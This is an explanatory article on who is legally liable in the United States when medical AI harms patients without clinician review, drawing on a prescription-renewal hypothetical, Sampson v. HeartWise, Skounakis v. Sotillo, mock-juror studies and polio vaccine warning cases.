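# Who is liable when medical AI acts without human review

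## Who can be sued when software harms a patient

When AI contributes to a patient's harm in the United States, tort law mostly determines who must compensate the patient. Tort law is the set of rules, different in each state, under which an injured person can sue for money. Judges developed these rules for clinicians who make decisions, the hospitals and clinics that employ them, and the companies that sell them drugs and equipment. The rules are fairly easy to apply to AI when a clinician checks its output, because the law then usually treats the clinician as the one who decided. Some systems now act without that check, and it is much less clear whom a patient can sue when one of them causes harm.

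Suppose a clinic uses an AI system to renew routine prescriptions. One of its patients, a 71-year-old woman, takes a blood thinner. In March a hospital treats her for a bleeding ulcer, and its doctors write to tell the clinic that she must stop taking the drug. The letter is saved in her record as a scanned image, which the AI system cannot read. In April the system renews the prescription for 90 days, and the pharmacy fills it. Three weeks later she bleeds so badly that she needs surgery.

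### Before, after or never

The clinic could have had a doctor or pharmacist check every renewal before it went out. In human review, a qualified person examines a particular AI output and can change it before it takes effect. This is useful only if the reviewer has the time, information and power to correct mistakes. Without these, a signature is only nominal review, as when a doctor approves 200 renewals an hour without opening a chart.

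The clinic could also let renewals go out and check them later. If a pharmacist reviews all of the day's renewals each evening, the patient may well get a phone call before she takes the first new tablet. If the pharmacist samples one renewal in twenty, hers will probably not be checked, and the sampling mostly protects later patients by exposing the problem with scanned letters. Or the clinic could check nothing. Either way, the renewal is an autonomous decision because it takes effect without human review of her case.

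### The clinician

A malpractice claim against a doctor is usually a claim of negligence, meaning that the doctor harmed the patient by failing to take the care the law requires. The patient must show that each of four things is more likely than not: the doctor owed her a duty of care, the doctor breached it, the breach caused her injury, and she suffered damage.

In the version where a doctor reviewed and approved the renewal, duty is easy to establish because the doctor was treating the patient. To decide whether the doctor breached that duty, the jury compares the doctor's conduct with the standard of care, which is the conduct expected of a reasonable professional in the same field. Expert witnesses testify about what competent doctors do, and a doctor who follows the practice of a respectable minority of colleagues usually escapes liability. Renewing a blood thinner without opening a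 recent hospital letter would probably fall short of the standard. Causation is harder to prove, because the patient has to show that stopping the drug would have prevented the bleed, and people with ulcers sometimes bleed even without a blood thinner.

A doctor who injures a patient by departing from accepted practice on the advice of an AI system is still likely to be liable. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* (Iong, 2026) reports that most legal experts hold the professional responsible for the final decision when AI only assists. Iong adds that once a tool is accurate and common enough, a doctor may be negligent for ignoring it.

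If no one reviews the renewal, the clinic's doctor still owes the patient a duty, but it is hard to say where the breach lies, because the doctor never saw the renewal. The patient's lawyer has to look for an earlier breach, perhaps the decision to put someone with her history on automatic renewals, or a doctor's decision to leave the system running despite knowing that it missed scanned letters.

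In Brookings' *When medical robots fail*, the law professor Frank Pasquale discusses a similar case, in which software manages prescription orders. If the software only warns of a dangerous interaction between two drugs, and the warning is wrong, he thinks the patient should be able to sue both the doctor and the vendor (the company that makes or supplies the system), though the doctor might still bear most or all of the responsibility. If the software blocks the prescription and the doctor cannot override it, he thinks the doctor is no longer responsible and the vendor should pay without proof of carelessness. This is an argument about what courts should do. His reason for clearing the doctor also depends on the doctor being unable to intervene, so it applies less clearly to a doctor who could have switched off automatic renewals for a risky patient.

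### The institution

The clinic can be liable in two ways. The first is vicarious liability, which makes it liable for wrongs its employees or agents commit in their work. If the clinic employs the pharmacist who carelessly approved the renewal, it owes damages even if its managers were careful. Many hospital doctors are independent contractors, but a hospital that presents them to patients as its own may still be liable for their wrongs.

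A clinic is vicariously liable only if an employee was negligent, unless a court treats the software's error as it would an employee's mistake. Iong sets out the case for doing so, along with a related idea, the non-delegable duty, under which a hospital remains responsible for safe care even when a machine does the work. Either rule would give patients a defendant with money and give hospitals a reason to test what they buy, but it might also deter hospitals from using helpful systems.

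The other theory is institutional negligence, an institution's liability for its own failures, such as careless selection or monitoring of staff and equipment. American hospitals already have a duty to check doctors' competence and record before admitting them to the staff, and again periodically, typically every two years. A court could extend this duty to software by analogy. A clinic buying renewal software would then have to ask how the vendor tested it, what errors other clinics had seen, and whether it could read the clinic's own records, and ask again after major updates. This is probably the patient's best claim against the clinic, because a trial run on a few hundred old charts might well have revealed the problem with the scanned letters.

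It is hard to define how carefully a hospital must vet AI, because courts tend to measure a hospital against what the average hospital does, and there is not much settled custom for buying AI. A small clinic also can't examine the inner workings of a vendor's model. New Mexico's Court of Appeals faced an older form of this problem in *Parker v. St. Vincent Hospital*, which concerned defective jaw implants. It refused to hold the hospital strictly liable for a badly designed implant that the treating doctor had chosen. It left open how far hospitals must investigate such devices themselves, but observed that an expensive duty to do so would be unwise if it added little to safety. Courts are even more reluctant to make hospitals supervise treatment decisions as clinicians make them, so a duty to monitor each AI output in real time looks unlikely.

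### The vendor

A patient suing the vendor would prefer to use strict product liability, which makes a maker liable for harm from a defective product without proof that the maker was careless. American courts adopted the doctrine in the 1960s, largely because injured consumers had trouble proving fault. Its classic statement, in the American Law Institute's 1965 summary of tort law, makes a seller liable even if it took all possible care, and even if the injured person bought nothing from it. So it does not matter that the clinic, not the patient, signed the contract for the software.

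She does have to show a defect, and the law recognises three kinds:

- **Manufacturing defect.** The item departs from its own design. A corrupted update that drops hospital letters at one clinic, and nowhere else, would be the software equivalent.
- **Design defect.** The flaw is in the plan, so every copy has it. Here the vendor built a system that renews blood thinners without reading scanned documents.
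- **Warning defect.** The product lacks adequate instructions or warnings. Perhaps the vendor knew about the scanned letters and never told its customers.

The defence lawyer Lanphear (2026) explains in *AI Enters the Exam Room* that courts use two main tests for whether a product's design is defective. The first is whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect, and the second is whether the design's risks outweigh its benefits. Lanphear expects plaintiffs to support such claims with published research, such as a *Nature Medicine* study in which an AI health tool recommended routine care for simulated cases that the researchers classed as emergencies.

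"Strict" liability is a little misleading as a name for design-defect claims. The maker's care is irrelevant to a manufacturing defect, but a jury weighing the risks and benefits of a design comes close to asking whether the vendor behaved reasonably. A system that renews wrongly once in 10,000 times, and less often than doctors do, may have no design defect, which would leave the harmed patient without a design-defect claim. Pasquale wants liability to reach further when software replaces the doctor. His Brookings essay compares the software's errors to the occasional bad item from a well-run factory. But a bad item departs from the factory's design, whereas an AI system can produce a wrong answer while running exactly as its makers intended. Courts would have to stretch the doctrine to cover such errors.

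### Is software a product?

An earlier obstacle is that strict product liability applies to products, while claims over services generally require proof of negligence. Courts traditionally treated software as a service, since it is intangible and companies license it more often than they sell it. They had a further reason with health software, because the program only made a recommendation and a physician decided. *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks* (Black, Iliadis and colleagues, 2026) finds that courts are especially reluctant to apply strict product liability when standalone software informs or advises. The physician's role stops being a good reason once the software itself sends the order to the pharmacy.

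Most of the recent rulings involve social media and chatbots, and Lanphear finds three approaches in them. Some courts ask whether each allegedly defective feature resembles something tangible, as a federal court in California did in 2023 with parental controls and content algorithms. Others ask whether the whole app resembles a mass-marketed product. A third group allows claims about an app's design but dismisses claims about the words and ideas it conveys.

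*Garcia v. Character Technologies* is the best-known decision about AI. A mother sued the maker of a chatbot app after her teenage son's suicide, and the company argued that the app was a service. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, of the federal court in Orlando, let the product claims go ahead. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in it, such as its failure to confirm users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. The ruling is a weak precedent because the judge was deciding only whether the suit could proceed if the mother's allegations were true, and one decision she cited, about the dating app Grindr, was a recommendation that no court had adopted. The court then refused to certify the ruling for an early appeal (The National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). Character.AI later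 settled (Stan, *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, 2026), so no higher court reviewed the judge's reasoning.

Elsewhere plaintiffs have had mixed results. In *Patterson v Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), a New York appeals court dismissed claims against social media companies over the content their algorithms recommended, relying on section 230, a federal statute that protects online platforms from liability as publishers of other people's content. The New York Attorney General (2026) has since filed a brief arguing that the court was wrong, and the appeal is under way. The decision may matter little for medical AI, because a model generates its own output, and Lanphear doubts that section 230 has much application there. In California, a jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in March 2026 for designing addictive features, though the court would not extend product liability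 to the platforms, as SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* recounts. Plaintiffs can evidently win without product liability, but they then have to prove that the company was careless.

OpenAI also disputes that its software is a product. In February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve suits whose plaintiffs blame ChatGPT for psychological harm and, in some cases, deaths. The threshold question in these suits is whether ChatGPT is a product, and OpenAI's filings describe it as a "software based service", according to The National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). In October 2026 OpenAI argued before a federal court in Florida, in suits over a mass shooting, that ChatGPT cannot be a product, as Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports. In one of the newer suits against the company, a Florida pastor alleges that health advice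 he got from ChatGPT, with no clinician in between, led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lungs, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*.

Alexander (2026) surveyed digital health litigation in January and found relatively few decisions and no consensus, and courts have not reached one since. The renewal system may be an easier case than a chatbot because an order to a pharmacy is hard to describe as an idea or an expression. A court that separates design from content could therefore treat the order as design, though this is a guess because courts have barely heard the argument.

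According to Crowell & Moring's *Is Medical Device Software a “Product”?*, vendors that successfully argue that their software is a service likely lose some defences available under product law. These include preemption, the displacement of state-law claims by federal law, and the learned intermediary rule.

### Warning the doctor instead of the patient

Under the learned intermediary rule, a maker of drugs or devices meets its duty to warn by warning the clinician instead of the patient. The rationale is that the clinician understands the warning, knows the patient, and controls access to the product.

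A vendor's manual might state plainly that the system does not read scanned documents. If a doctor reviews each renewal, the doctor knows to open the scans, and the vendor has a good defense against a claim that it failed to warn. If nobody reviews renewals, the warning reaches whoever installed the software, but no clinician applies it to the patient. The reason for the rule that warning the doctor is enough is then gone, whether or not a court would agree. Alexander raises a similar doubt about devices whose makers keep dealing directly with patients, for example through software updates, and the rule has older exceptions for some vaccines. Pasquale argues in the Brookings essay that a broad reading of the rule protects vendors too much even when a doctor is involved.

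A vendor might warn patients directly that the tool is not for diagnosis or treatment. Lanphear, who writes for defence lawyers, is not confident that such a notice will be enough when the product's design encourages people to use it for those purposes.

### Dividing the damages

Several defendants may be liable for one injury. Suppose a patient's losses total $1 million, and the jury assigns 20% of the fault to the reviewing doctor, 50% to the clinic and 30% to the vendor. Under joint and several liability, the patient can collect the full $1 million from any one of them. A defendant that pays more than its share can then claim the excess from the others, a right called contribution. Under purely several liability, each defendant owes only its own share.

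The difference matters most when a defendant cannot pay. If the vendor is a bankrupt start-up, the clinic and the doctor must cover its $300,000 share under joint and several liability, while under several liability the patient loses that money. States mix the two rules. California, for example, generally keeps joint liability for economic losses such as medical bills but limits each defendant to its own share of damages for pain and suffering. If the doctor is the clinic's employee, the clinic is liable for the doctor's share as well as its own, 70% in total.

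We can mostly only guess how a jury would set the shares of fault in an AI case. Black and colleagues find little case law on apportionment, and so many parties contribute to a single AI output, from data suppliers to clinicians, that it is hard to show who caused what. Without a reviewing doctor, the jury has one fewer person to find at fault. The clinic and vendor might then carry larger shares, or the jury might find that neither was at fault.

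### When nobody made the decision

The patient cannot sue the software because it has no legal personality. Iong uses the term "accountability gap" for what can arise when a fully autonomous system causes harm without direct human involvement. In *Decoding U.S. Tort Liability in Healthcare's Black-Box AI Era*, Duffourc and Gerke (2024) argue that a gap is likely when black-box AI, whose reasoning people cannot follow, causes an injury even though it worked as designed and its manufacturer complied with safety regulations.

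The woman with the ulcer is not quite in that position, because an expert witness can find and explain a system's inability to read scanned letters. Her case would be harder if the hospital's letter had been ordinary text and the system had processed it but renewed the drug anyway, for reasons nobody could reconstruct, after handling thousands of similar charts correctly. A doctor who read that letter and renewed the drug would almost certainly have been negligent. But malpractice law is designed for cases where a person made the decision and fell short of the standard of care, and here no person made it. The patient could still argue that the people who built, bought or switched on the system were careless months earlier, but quite possibly they were not.

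## Heart screening software with a doctor in charge: Sampson v. HeartWise

In May 2023, the Alabama Supreme Court ruled in *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al*, a case about a 29-year-old man who died 17 days after a clinic told him he was healthy. The screening software was much simpler than a modern AI model but did a similar job. It turned test results into a report that a doctor could accept or question before the results reached the patient.

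### A clean bill of health

Joshua Sampson's father died in December 2014, at 56, of a congenital heart defect, and the family wanted to find out who had inherited it. In August 2015 Sampson went to Isaac Health, a clinic in Albertville, Alabama, owned by two family doctors, William Nixon and Jeffrey Saylor. The clinic licensed a heart screening programme of up to 31 tests from HeartWise, a company in Austin, Texas.

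Clinic staff ran the tests and sent the measurements to Austin. HeartWise employees entered them into the company's software, which compared each result with a set of protocols and generated a report marking each one normal or abnormal. No doctor at HeartWise checked the report before it went back to the clinic. Saylor read Sampson's EKG himself and thought it was normal. He also reviewed the finished report, which listed the ultrasound measurements of the heart's main pumping chamber as normal. According to Saylor, the clinic's own technician took those measurements, HeartWise probably never received the images, and nobody interpreted them while Sampson was alive.

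In September a nurse practitioner reviewed the report with Sampson and his mother, and advised him to lose weight, exercise and give up tobacco. His mother testified that he asked whether he was healthy and could go on with his life, and that the nurse practitioner said yes. On October 5 he collapsed while working on a construction project at home and died the same day. A private autopsy found hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a congenital disease of the heart muscle.

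A human did review the results, since Saylor saw the report and could have ordered more tests. But he reviewed a summary of measurements, and no one read the images they came from.

### Who stayed in the case

Sampson's widow, Alicia, sued HeartWise, the clinic and both doctors for wrongful death. She accused all of them of negligence, and HeartWise and the clinic of fraud as well. The trial judge threw out the whole case before trial. The Supreme Court revived part of it:

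| Defendant | Negligence | Fraud |
|---|---|---|
| The two doctors | Revived | No claim |
| Isaac Health | Revived | Dismissed |
| HeartWise | Dismissed | Revived |

The doctors and their clinic lost on a procedural point. They had never asked the trial judge to dismiss the negligence claims, so the judge should not have done so. The Supreme Court did not decide whether the doctors or the clinic had been careless.

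The negligence claim against HeartWise failed for several reasons, the first of which was the licence. Under clause 2.4, the clinic "retains final decision-making authority with respect to patient care". Under other clauses, HeartWise processed reports to help the physician, and the clinic remained free to practise medicine as before. The court concluded that HeartWise had to supply software with accurate protocols, enter the data correctly and return the report. The doctors were responsible for interpreting scans, diagnosing patients and referring them to specialists.

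Alicia Sampson argued that HeartWise owed her husband a duty of care because a mistake in its report could foreseeably injure a patient. The court agreed that such a mistake could cause injury, but said HeartWise would be responsible only for mistakes in the data entry or the protocols. Her complaint alleged neither kind of mistake and instead accused HeartWise of failing to diagnose her husband.

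Her own expert witnesses also helped HeartWise. The cardiologist Joseph Salloum testified that the programme suited people in their fifties, and that the clinic should never have put a 29-year-old through it. He added that he was not criticising HeartWise. No expert testified that the company had designed the programme negligently, and the complaint had not alleged it.

The court's last reason came from Alabama's medical liability statute, which covers claims about diagnosis and treatment. Both sides agreed that HeartWise was not a "healthcare provider" under the statute. The court reasoned that the widow's complaint was about medical care, so she could not hold HeartWise at fault for it.

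The fraud claim against HeartWise survived because of its advertising. HeartWise told the court that only the doctors gave patients answers about their hearts, but its brochure had told patients that the assessment eliminated "months of experimentation finding the right diagnosis". Sampson's mother testified that the family had probably looked at the company's website together before booking, though she also thought he would have gone on the recommendation of his sister, a nurse. One justice would have dismissed the claim for lack of evidence that Sampson relied on the website, but the majority left the question to a jury.

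### The same case without a doctor

If the software had sent its report straight to Sampson without a doctor looking at it, the court's argument from the licence would be much weaker. The contract could still give the clinic the final decision, but a judge could hardly say that interpreting the results was the job of doctors who never saw them. Responsibility might move to the clinic for using the software that way, or to HeartWise for offering it. HeartWise's distinction between screening and diagnosis would also be weaker, because a patient who receives only the word "normal" will probably take it as a diagnosis.

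The failures of pleading and proof would remain even without a doctor in the process. A plaintiff who never alleges that the protocols were wrong, and whose experts decline to criticise them, will lose either way, though the next plaintiff's lawyer can avoid both problems.

The statutory argument is more worrying for patients. If software makes a diagnosis alone, the patient's complaint is still about medical care, and the vendor may still not be a healthcare provider. The same reasoning could then protect the vendor from liability even when there is no negligent doctor to sue. A court might avoid that result by treating the vendor's mistake as ordinary negligence outside the statute, but the Alabama judges did not need to consider that option.

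### What other courts have done

In *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI* (2024), Stanford researchers Mello and Guha looked for a pattern in cases like this one. They reviewed 803 court cases and studied 51 decisions about physical injuries from AI or other software, some of them outside medicine. They sorted the medical claims into three groups.

One group of cases involves software that manages care or resources. In *Lowe v. Cerner*, for example, the court upheld a claim that a drug-management program's confusing screen led doctors to believe they had scheduled medication when they had not. Another group involves software inside devices such as surgical robots and infusion pumps. Patients in these cases often sue the hospital or its staff over how they used or maintained the device. One such suit followed a mistake in reprogramming a pump that led to a lethal dose of morphine.

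*Sampson* belongs to the remaining group, in which a clinician consults software before making a decision. Mello and Guha write that the case could go to trial because the doctors allegedly should have questioned the software's result. That was roughly the widow's theory, but the court revived the case only because of the procedural error. Some courts have allowed negligence claims against developers in this group, but in a non-medical case, a court dismissed design-defect claims on the ground that algorithms aren't products.

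Plaintiffs in all three groups struggled when they could not identify a specific flaw in the software, even if they showed that it had produced a wrong answer. Mello and Guha also found that courts do not seem to distinguish AI from older software, so a ruling about HeartWise's simple program could well influence a case about a modern model. The 51 decisions they studied are a better guide to which arguments judges accept than to how often patients get money, because many suits settle without a ruling.

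In *Skounakis v. Sotillo* (2018), before the Appellate Division of the Superior Court of New Jersey, the developer remained in the case even though a doctor was involved. Dr. Melissa Sotillo was treating Michelle Skounakis for weight loss with the help of a computer program from the company Dr. G's. After almost six months, Skounakis had stopped losing weight, and Sotillo followed the program and prescribed the thyroid drug Cytomel. Skounakis was already taking phendimetrazine, an appetite suppressant. She died of a blocked coronary artery within fifteen days.

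Her husband sued both the doctor and the company. His expert, a cardiologist, was prepared to testify that the two drugs together had caused her death, and that a program recommending them fell below the standard of care. The trial court excluded this testimony, partly because he was not a software expert, and then dismissed the case for lack of expert evidence. The appeals court reversed both decisions and sent the claims against the doctor and the company to trial. It reasoned that the cardiologist did not need to know how the program worked to criticise the choice of drugs.

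This could help patients harmed by AI that nobody can explain, since a doctor may be able to show that a recommendation was bad without explaining how the model reached it. However, the ruling is not binding in other cases, and it decided only whether the expert could testify. *Malpractice by a Computerized Decision-Support Tool?* (Weiss, 2018) lists questions the ruling left open, including what standard of care applies to a program and whether the learned intermediary rule could protect its developer.

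The evidence probably explains much of the difference between the two cases. The New Jersey expert blamed the program's recommendation, whereas the Alabama expert blamed the clinic for choosing the wrong patient. So even when a doctor makes the final decision, the vendor's liability depends partly on whether the plaintiff can show that its software gave bad advice.

### The clinician as liability sink

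A doctor who makes the final decision can still have little influence over how the software performs. Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence* that this arrangement can be unfair to clinicians. A liability sink is a person who bears legal liability for a system's errors despite having little control over them. Lawton, who heads clinical AI at a group of hospitals in Bradford, England, lists himself in the paper's conflict-of-interest statement as "a potential liability sink".

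The paper's example is a system that recommends insulin for a patient with diabetes. The doctor can accept the recommendation or make her own decision. She may not know that the system is less accurate for patients from some ethnic backgrounds, because she has never seen its training data. The recommendation may also make her doubt her own judgement. If she accepts it and the patient is harmed, she is legally responsible for a decision she was in a poor position to check.

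Patients have practical reasons to sue the doctor anyway. Lawton and colleagues explain that under the law of England and Wales, a negligence claim against a clinician needs less evidence than a product liability claim against the developer. Vicarious liability then lets the patient recover damages from the clinician's employer, who can pay. The clinician can try to recover part of the money from the developer, but she would have to prove that the developer was liable too, and the contract may rule out such a claim. American patients face similar obstacles when they sue software companies, so they too have reason to start with the doctor.

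The idea builds on the "moral crumple zone", which the researcher M. C. Elish described in 2019. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that the person closest to an automated system can absorb the blame when the whole system fails, which protects the system at that person's expense. Her concept covers every kind of blame, while Lawton and colleagues are mainly concerned with legal liability.

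One argument for holding the clinician liable is that the clinician is the last person able to stop the error. Weiss points out that without Sotillo's prescription, a pharmacy could not have dispensed either of the drugs Michelle Skounakis took. He expects courts to hold that doctors cannot delegate their duty to exercise medical judgement to a program. The Cytomel label also warned against using the drug for weight loss, so a doctor who read it would have had good reason to reject the program's advice. Excusing doctors in such cases would remove an incentive to check that advice.

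This reply is persuasive in *Skounakis*, because the information was on the label and the doctor could refuse. It is much less persuasive when the error is hidden in the software's training data, or when the clinic gives the doctor a few seconds per case. Lawton and colleagues accept that clinicians should be liable for decisions they understand and control. They prefer systems that predict each treatment's results and leave the choice to doctor and patient, instead of issuing a recommendation for the doctor to approve.

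### How mock jurors judge the doctor

Few real verdicts exist to test these arguments. The head of The Doctors Company, a large American malpractice insurer, has seen almost no AI-related lawsuits so far, according to KevinMD's *Why AI has outpaced medical malpractice law* (2026). Researchers have therefore asked members of the public to judge invented cases.

Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, surveyed about 2,000 American adults in March 2020 and analysed the answers of the 1,356 who passed their checks. Each participant read about a doctor treating a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug, 900 mg every three weeks, or an unusual dose of 4,500 mg. The doctor either followed the advice or gave the other dose, and in every version the treatment harmed the patient. Participants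 then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in 2023 with 1,202 American adults. The average ratings were as follows, with higher numbers better for the doctor:

| AI's advice | Doctor's decision | Americans, 2020 | Americans, 2023 |
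|---|---|---:|---:|
| Standard dose | Followed it | 5.77 | 5.45 |
| Unusual dose | Followed it | 5.09 | 5.16 |
| Unusual dose | Gave the standard dose | 4.55 | 5.03 |
| Standard dose | Gave the unusual dose | 3.87 | 4.74 |

Participants judged the doctor most favorably for following advice to give standard care, and most harshly for overriding it. In 2020, they were slightly harder on a doctor who rejected advice to give five times the standard dose than on one who followed it. By 2023 that difference had practically disappeared, and the penalty for overriding advice to give standard care had shrunk from 1.90 points to 0.71. The two samples came from different survey panels, so this may not be a real change in attitudes.

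Tacconelli and colleagues also surveyed 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians, because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. The physicians were more lenient overall, but they too preferred a doctor who followed standard advice (6.03) to one who overrode it (5.31). A weakness of both experiments is that the treatment always caused harm, so whenever the doctor rejected the AI's advice, participants could conclude with hindsight that the AI had been right.

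Radiologists face a related problem when they miss something that AI has flagged. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports on a study in *NEJM AI*, led by Michael Bernstein of Brown University, that first appeared in 2025. Participants read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer on a scan. They then answered yes or no to whether the radiologist had met the duty of care, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*. The researchers varied whether an AI system had also read the scan, what it had found, and whether participants learned its error rate.

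AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that in the cancer case, 65.2% of participants sided with the patient when there was no AI. That share was 63.5% when the AI had also missed the cancer and 78.7% when the AI had caught it. Agreeing with the AI therefore gave the radiologist practically no protection, but disagreeing with it made participants more likely to side with the patient. In the brain-bleed case, half sided with the patient when the AI had also missed the bleed, and 72.9% did when it had caught it.

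Disclosing the AI's error rates helped the radiologist. When participants learned that half of the AI's positive findings were false alarms, support for the patient fell from 72.9% to 48.8% in the brain-bleed case, but only from 78.7% to 73.1% in the cancer case. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that when the AI had also missed the bleed, support for the patient fell from half to a third once participants knew how often the AI's negative findings were wrong. A radiologist's lawyer would therefore want good data on the AI's errors, which the vendor may be best placed to supply.

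Whether a radiologist reads the scan before seeing the AI's result can also affect how jurors assign blame. In a follow-up study in *Nature Health*, nearly 300 mock jurors considered a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged, according to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*. One group was told that the radiologist read the scan once, after the AI had flagged it. The other was told that the radiologist read it both before and after seeing the AI's result. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) reports that jurors sided with the patient less often when the radiologist had read the scan twice. The radiologist missed the same bleed in both versions, so jurors were giving credit for the procedure. A second reading may well catch more errors in practice, but the experiment did not test that.

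Mock jurors reading a short summary are a poor substitute for a jury that hears rival experts and deliberates for days. The experiments also always included a doctor, so they cannot show how jurors would divide blame between a clinic and a vendor if no doctor were involved. But their results fit a finding by Johns Hopkins researchers, which Bettelheim also reports, that people consistently considered physicians more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators.

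### What a signature is worth to the vendor

A vendor has good reasons to keep a doctor in the process. In *Sampson*, the licence gave the doctors the final decision, which helped defeat the negligence claim against HeartWise. A doctor also gives the patient an easier defendant to sue and jurors someone familiar to blame. Lawton and colleagues add that companies can bring a product to market faster and more cheaply if they present it as support for clinicians rather than as a diagnostic tool.

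These benefits depend very little on how good the review is. The Alabama court dismissed the negligence claim against HeartWise without asking how long Saylor had spent on the report or whether he could have recognised a mistake in it. Vendors may still be liable if their software gives plainly bad advice, as *Skounakis* suggests, or if they exaggerate what it can do, so they have some reason to improve it but less reason to care whether the doctor's review is real.

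The threat of a lawsuit encourages doctors to check the AI's output, but Bernstein worries that it will also push them to order unnecessary scans whenever the AI flags something. The American Medical Association insists that doctors stay involved, according to Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), but it also wants laws to protect them when AI products harm patients. A clinic that employs the doctor shares the liability, so it has a reason to allow enough time for review, but it also pays for that time.

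A doctor who approves 200 prescription renewals an hour has 18 seconds for each. A clause like HeartWise's would still give that doctor the final decision, and a vendor that redesigned its system to allow three minutes per renewal might gain little extra legal protection.

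## Vaccines given without a doctor's judgement

Long before medical AI, American courts ruled on a medical product that reached patients without a doctor's judgement. In the 1960s and 1970s, public clinics gave live polio vaccine to anyone who came, and a very few people caught polio from it. The maker, Wyeth, relied on the learned intermediary rule, under which a warning to the doctor is enough. Two federal appeals courts rejected that defence because no doctor had judged whether the particular patient should take the vaccine.

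### A mass clinic in West Yellowstone

Glynn Davis was 39 and healthy when he took Wyeth's polio vaccine in March 1963. Within 30 days he had symptoms of polio, and he remained paralysed from the waist down. According to the Ninth Circuit's *Davis v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1968), a medical society in eastern Idaho organised the area's vaccination clinics. A pharmacist ran the one in West Yellowstone, Montana, because the town had no doctor. One of Wyeth's salesmen managed the campaign for the society and arranged posters urging people to get vaccinated.

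Six months earlier, the Surgeon General had announced that the type of vaccine Davis took carried a polio risk of less than one case per million doses, mostly among adults. His advisers recommended that mass campaigns give it only to children. Wyeth's salesman told the medical society about this, and Wyeth put excerpts from the report in the package with every 100-dose bottle. The society included adults in its campaign anyway. The pharmacist did not read the insert, and nobody told Davis about the risk.

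Wyeth argued that such a small risk did not require a warning. The judges compared it with the risk of catching polio naturally, which federal health officials had put at 0.9 per million for people over 20 in 1962. The two risks were about equal for Davis, so he had a real choice and needed the information to make it. The comparison was rough because it counted only one year of natural risk, while a vaccine can protect for many, but it also understated the vaccine's risk to adults by using an overall figure.

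Wyeth also argued that it had warned its customer, the medical society. The court replied that warning a doctor is normally enough because the doctor weighs the drug's risks against the patient's needs. This vaccine was a prescription drug in name, but the clinics gave it to everyone who came. The society could not accept the risk on their behalf, so Wyeth had to warn people itself or oblige the society to do so. Posters, spoken warnings or a form to sign would have been easy to arrange.

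The majority overturned a jury verdict for Wyeth and ordered a new trial, at which Davis would still have to prove that the vaccine had caused his polio. One judge dissented, pointing out that the society had known about the risk and had run the clinics.

### A nurse who had read the warning

Wyeth had helped to run the campaign in *Davis*, but in *Reyes v. Wyeth Laboratories* (5th Cir. 1974) it had only shipped vaccine to the Texas health department. In May 1970 a nurse at a county clinic in Mission, Texas, gave two drops of the vaccine to eight-month-old Anita Reyes with no doctor present. The nurse had read Wyeth's insert, but the clinic's nurses did not usually pass on its warnings. Anita's mother, whose main language was Spanish, signed a form that released the state from liability and mentioned no risks. About two weeks later Anita fell ill with polio, which paralysed her from the waist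 down.

Wyeth's experts testified that she had probably caught a wild strain during a local epidemic. The jury blamed the vaccine and awarded $200,000, and the appeals court upheld the verdict. Wyeth said it had not known how the clinic would give the vaccine, but one of its witnesses had testified that the industry knew most people got it at mass or county clinics. The court held that a drug with a small, unavoidable risk throughout the population requires either a warning the recipient can understand or an individual medical judgement that the patient should have it.

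The American Academy of Pediatrics told the court that warnings would frighten people away from vaccination. A group of state epidemiologists added that no warning was needed once experts had decided that everyone should be vaccinated. The court answered that a statistical case for vaccinating everyone is not a judgement about one patient. Anita's parents also had an alternative, an injected vaccine made from killed virus. AI vendors may well get the same answer if they argue that their system makes fewer mistakes than doctors on average.

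*Reyes* also made it easier to prove that the missing warning mattered. The court presumed that Anita's parents would have read a warning and acted on it, unless Wyeth could show otherwise. It held Wyeth liable even though it said only that heeding one would "perhaps" have prevented her polio.

### From vaccines to advertised drugs

In 1997 the American Law Institute included a similar rule in its *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a successor to its 1965 summary. The new Restatement binds a court only if the court adopts it. Under section 6(d)(2), the maker of a prescription drug or medical device must warn the patient if it knows, or has reason to know, that clinicians will be unable to use its warnings to protect the patient. The institute left open whether makers that advertise to patients must also warn them.

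In *Saray Perez, et al. v. Wyeth Laboratories, Inc., et al* (1999), five of the seven judges on the New Jersey Supreme Court ruled that a company which markets a drug directly to patients must give them adequate warnings. A court will presume that warnings are adequate if they comply with the rules of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Wyeth had advertised Norplant, a contraceptive implanted in the arm, on television and in women's magazines. According to the women who sued, the advertisements praised its convenience and did not mention side effects or the pain and scarring that removal could cause. The court ruled this way even though the patients had an intermediary, because a health professional had to implant the capsules.

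The court cited research suggesting that a general warning such as "see your doctor" tends to reassure patients. An app's notice that AI can make mistakes may reassure users in much the same way. Earlier in 1999 the Fifth Circuit had reached the opposite result about Norplant under Texas law. The exception for products that reach patients without any medical judgement has a stronger basis because it does not depend on how the company advertises.

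### What a vendor would have to tell the patient

A vendor that sells software to renew prescriptions without human review can hardly deny knowing that no doctor will intervene. If a court treats the software as a medical device, or extends the vaccine rule to it by analogy, the vendor must warn patients or make the clinic warn them.

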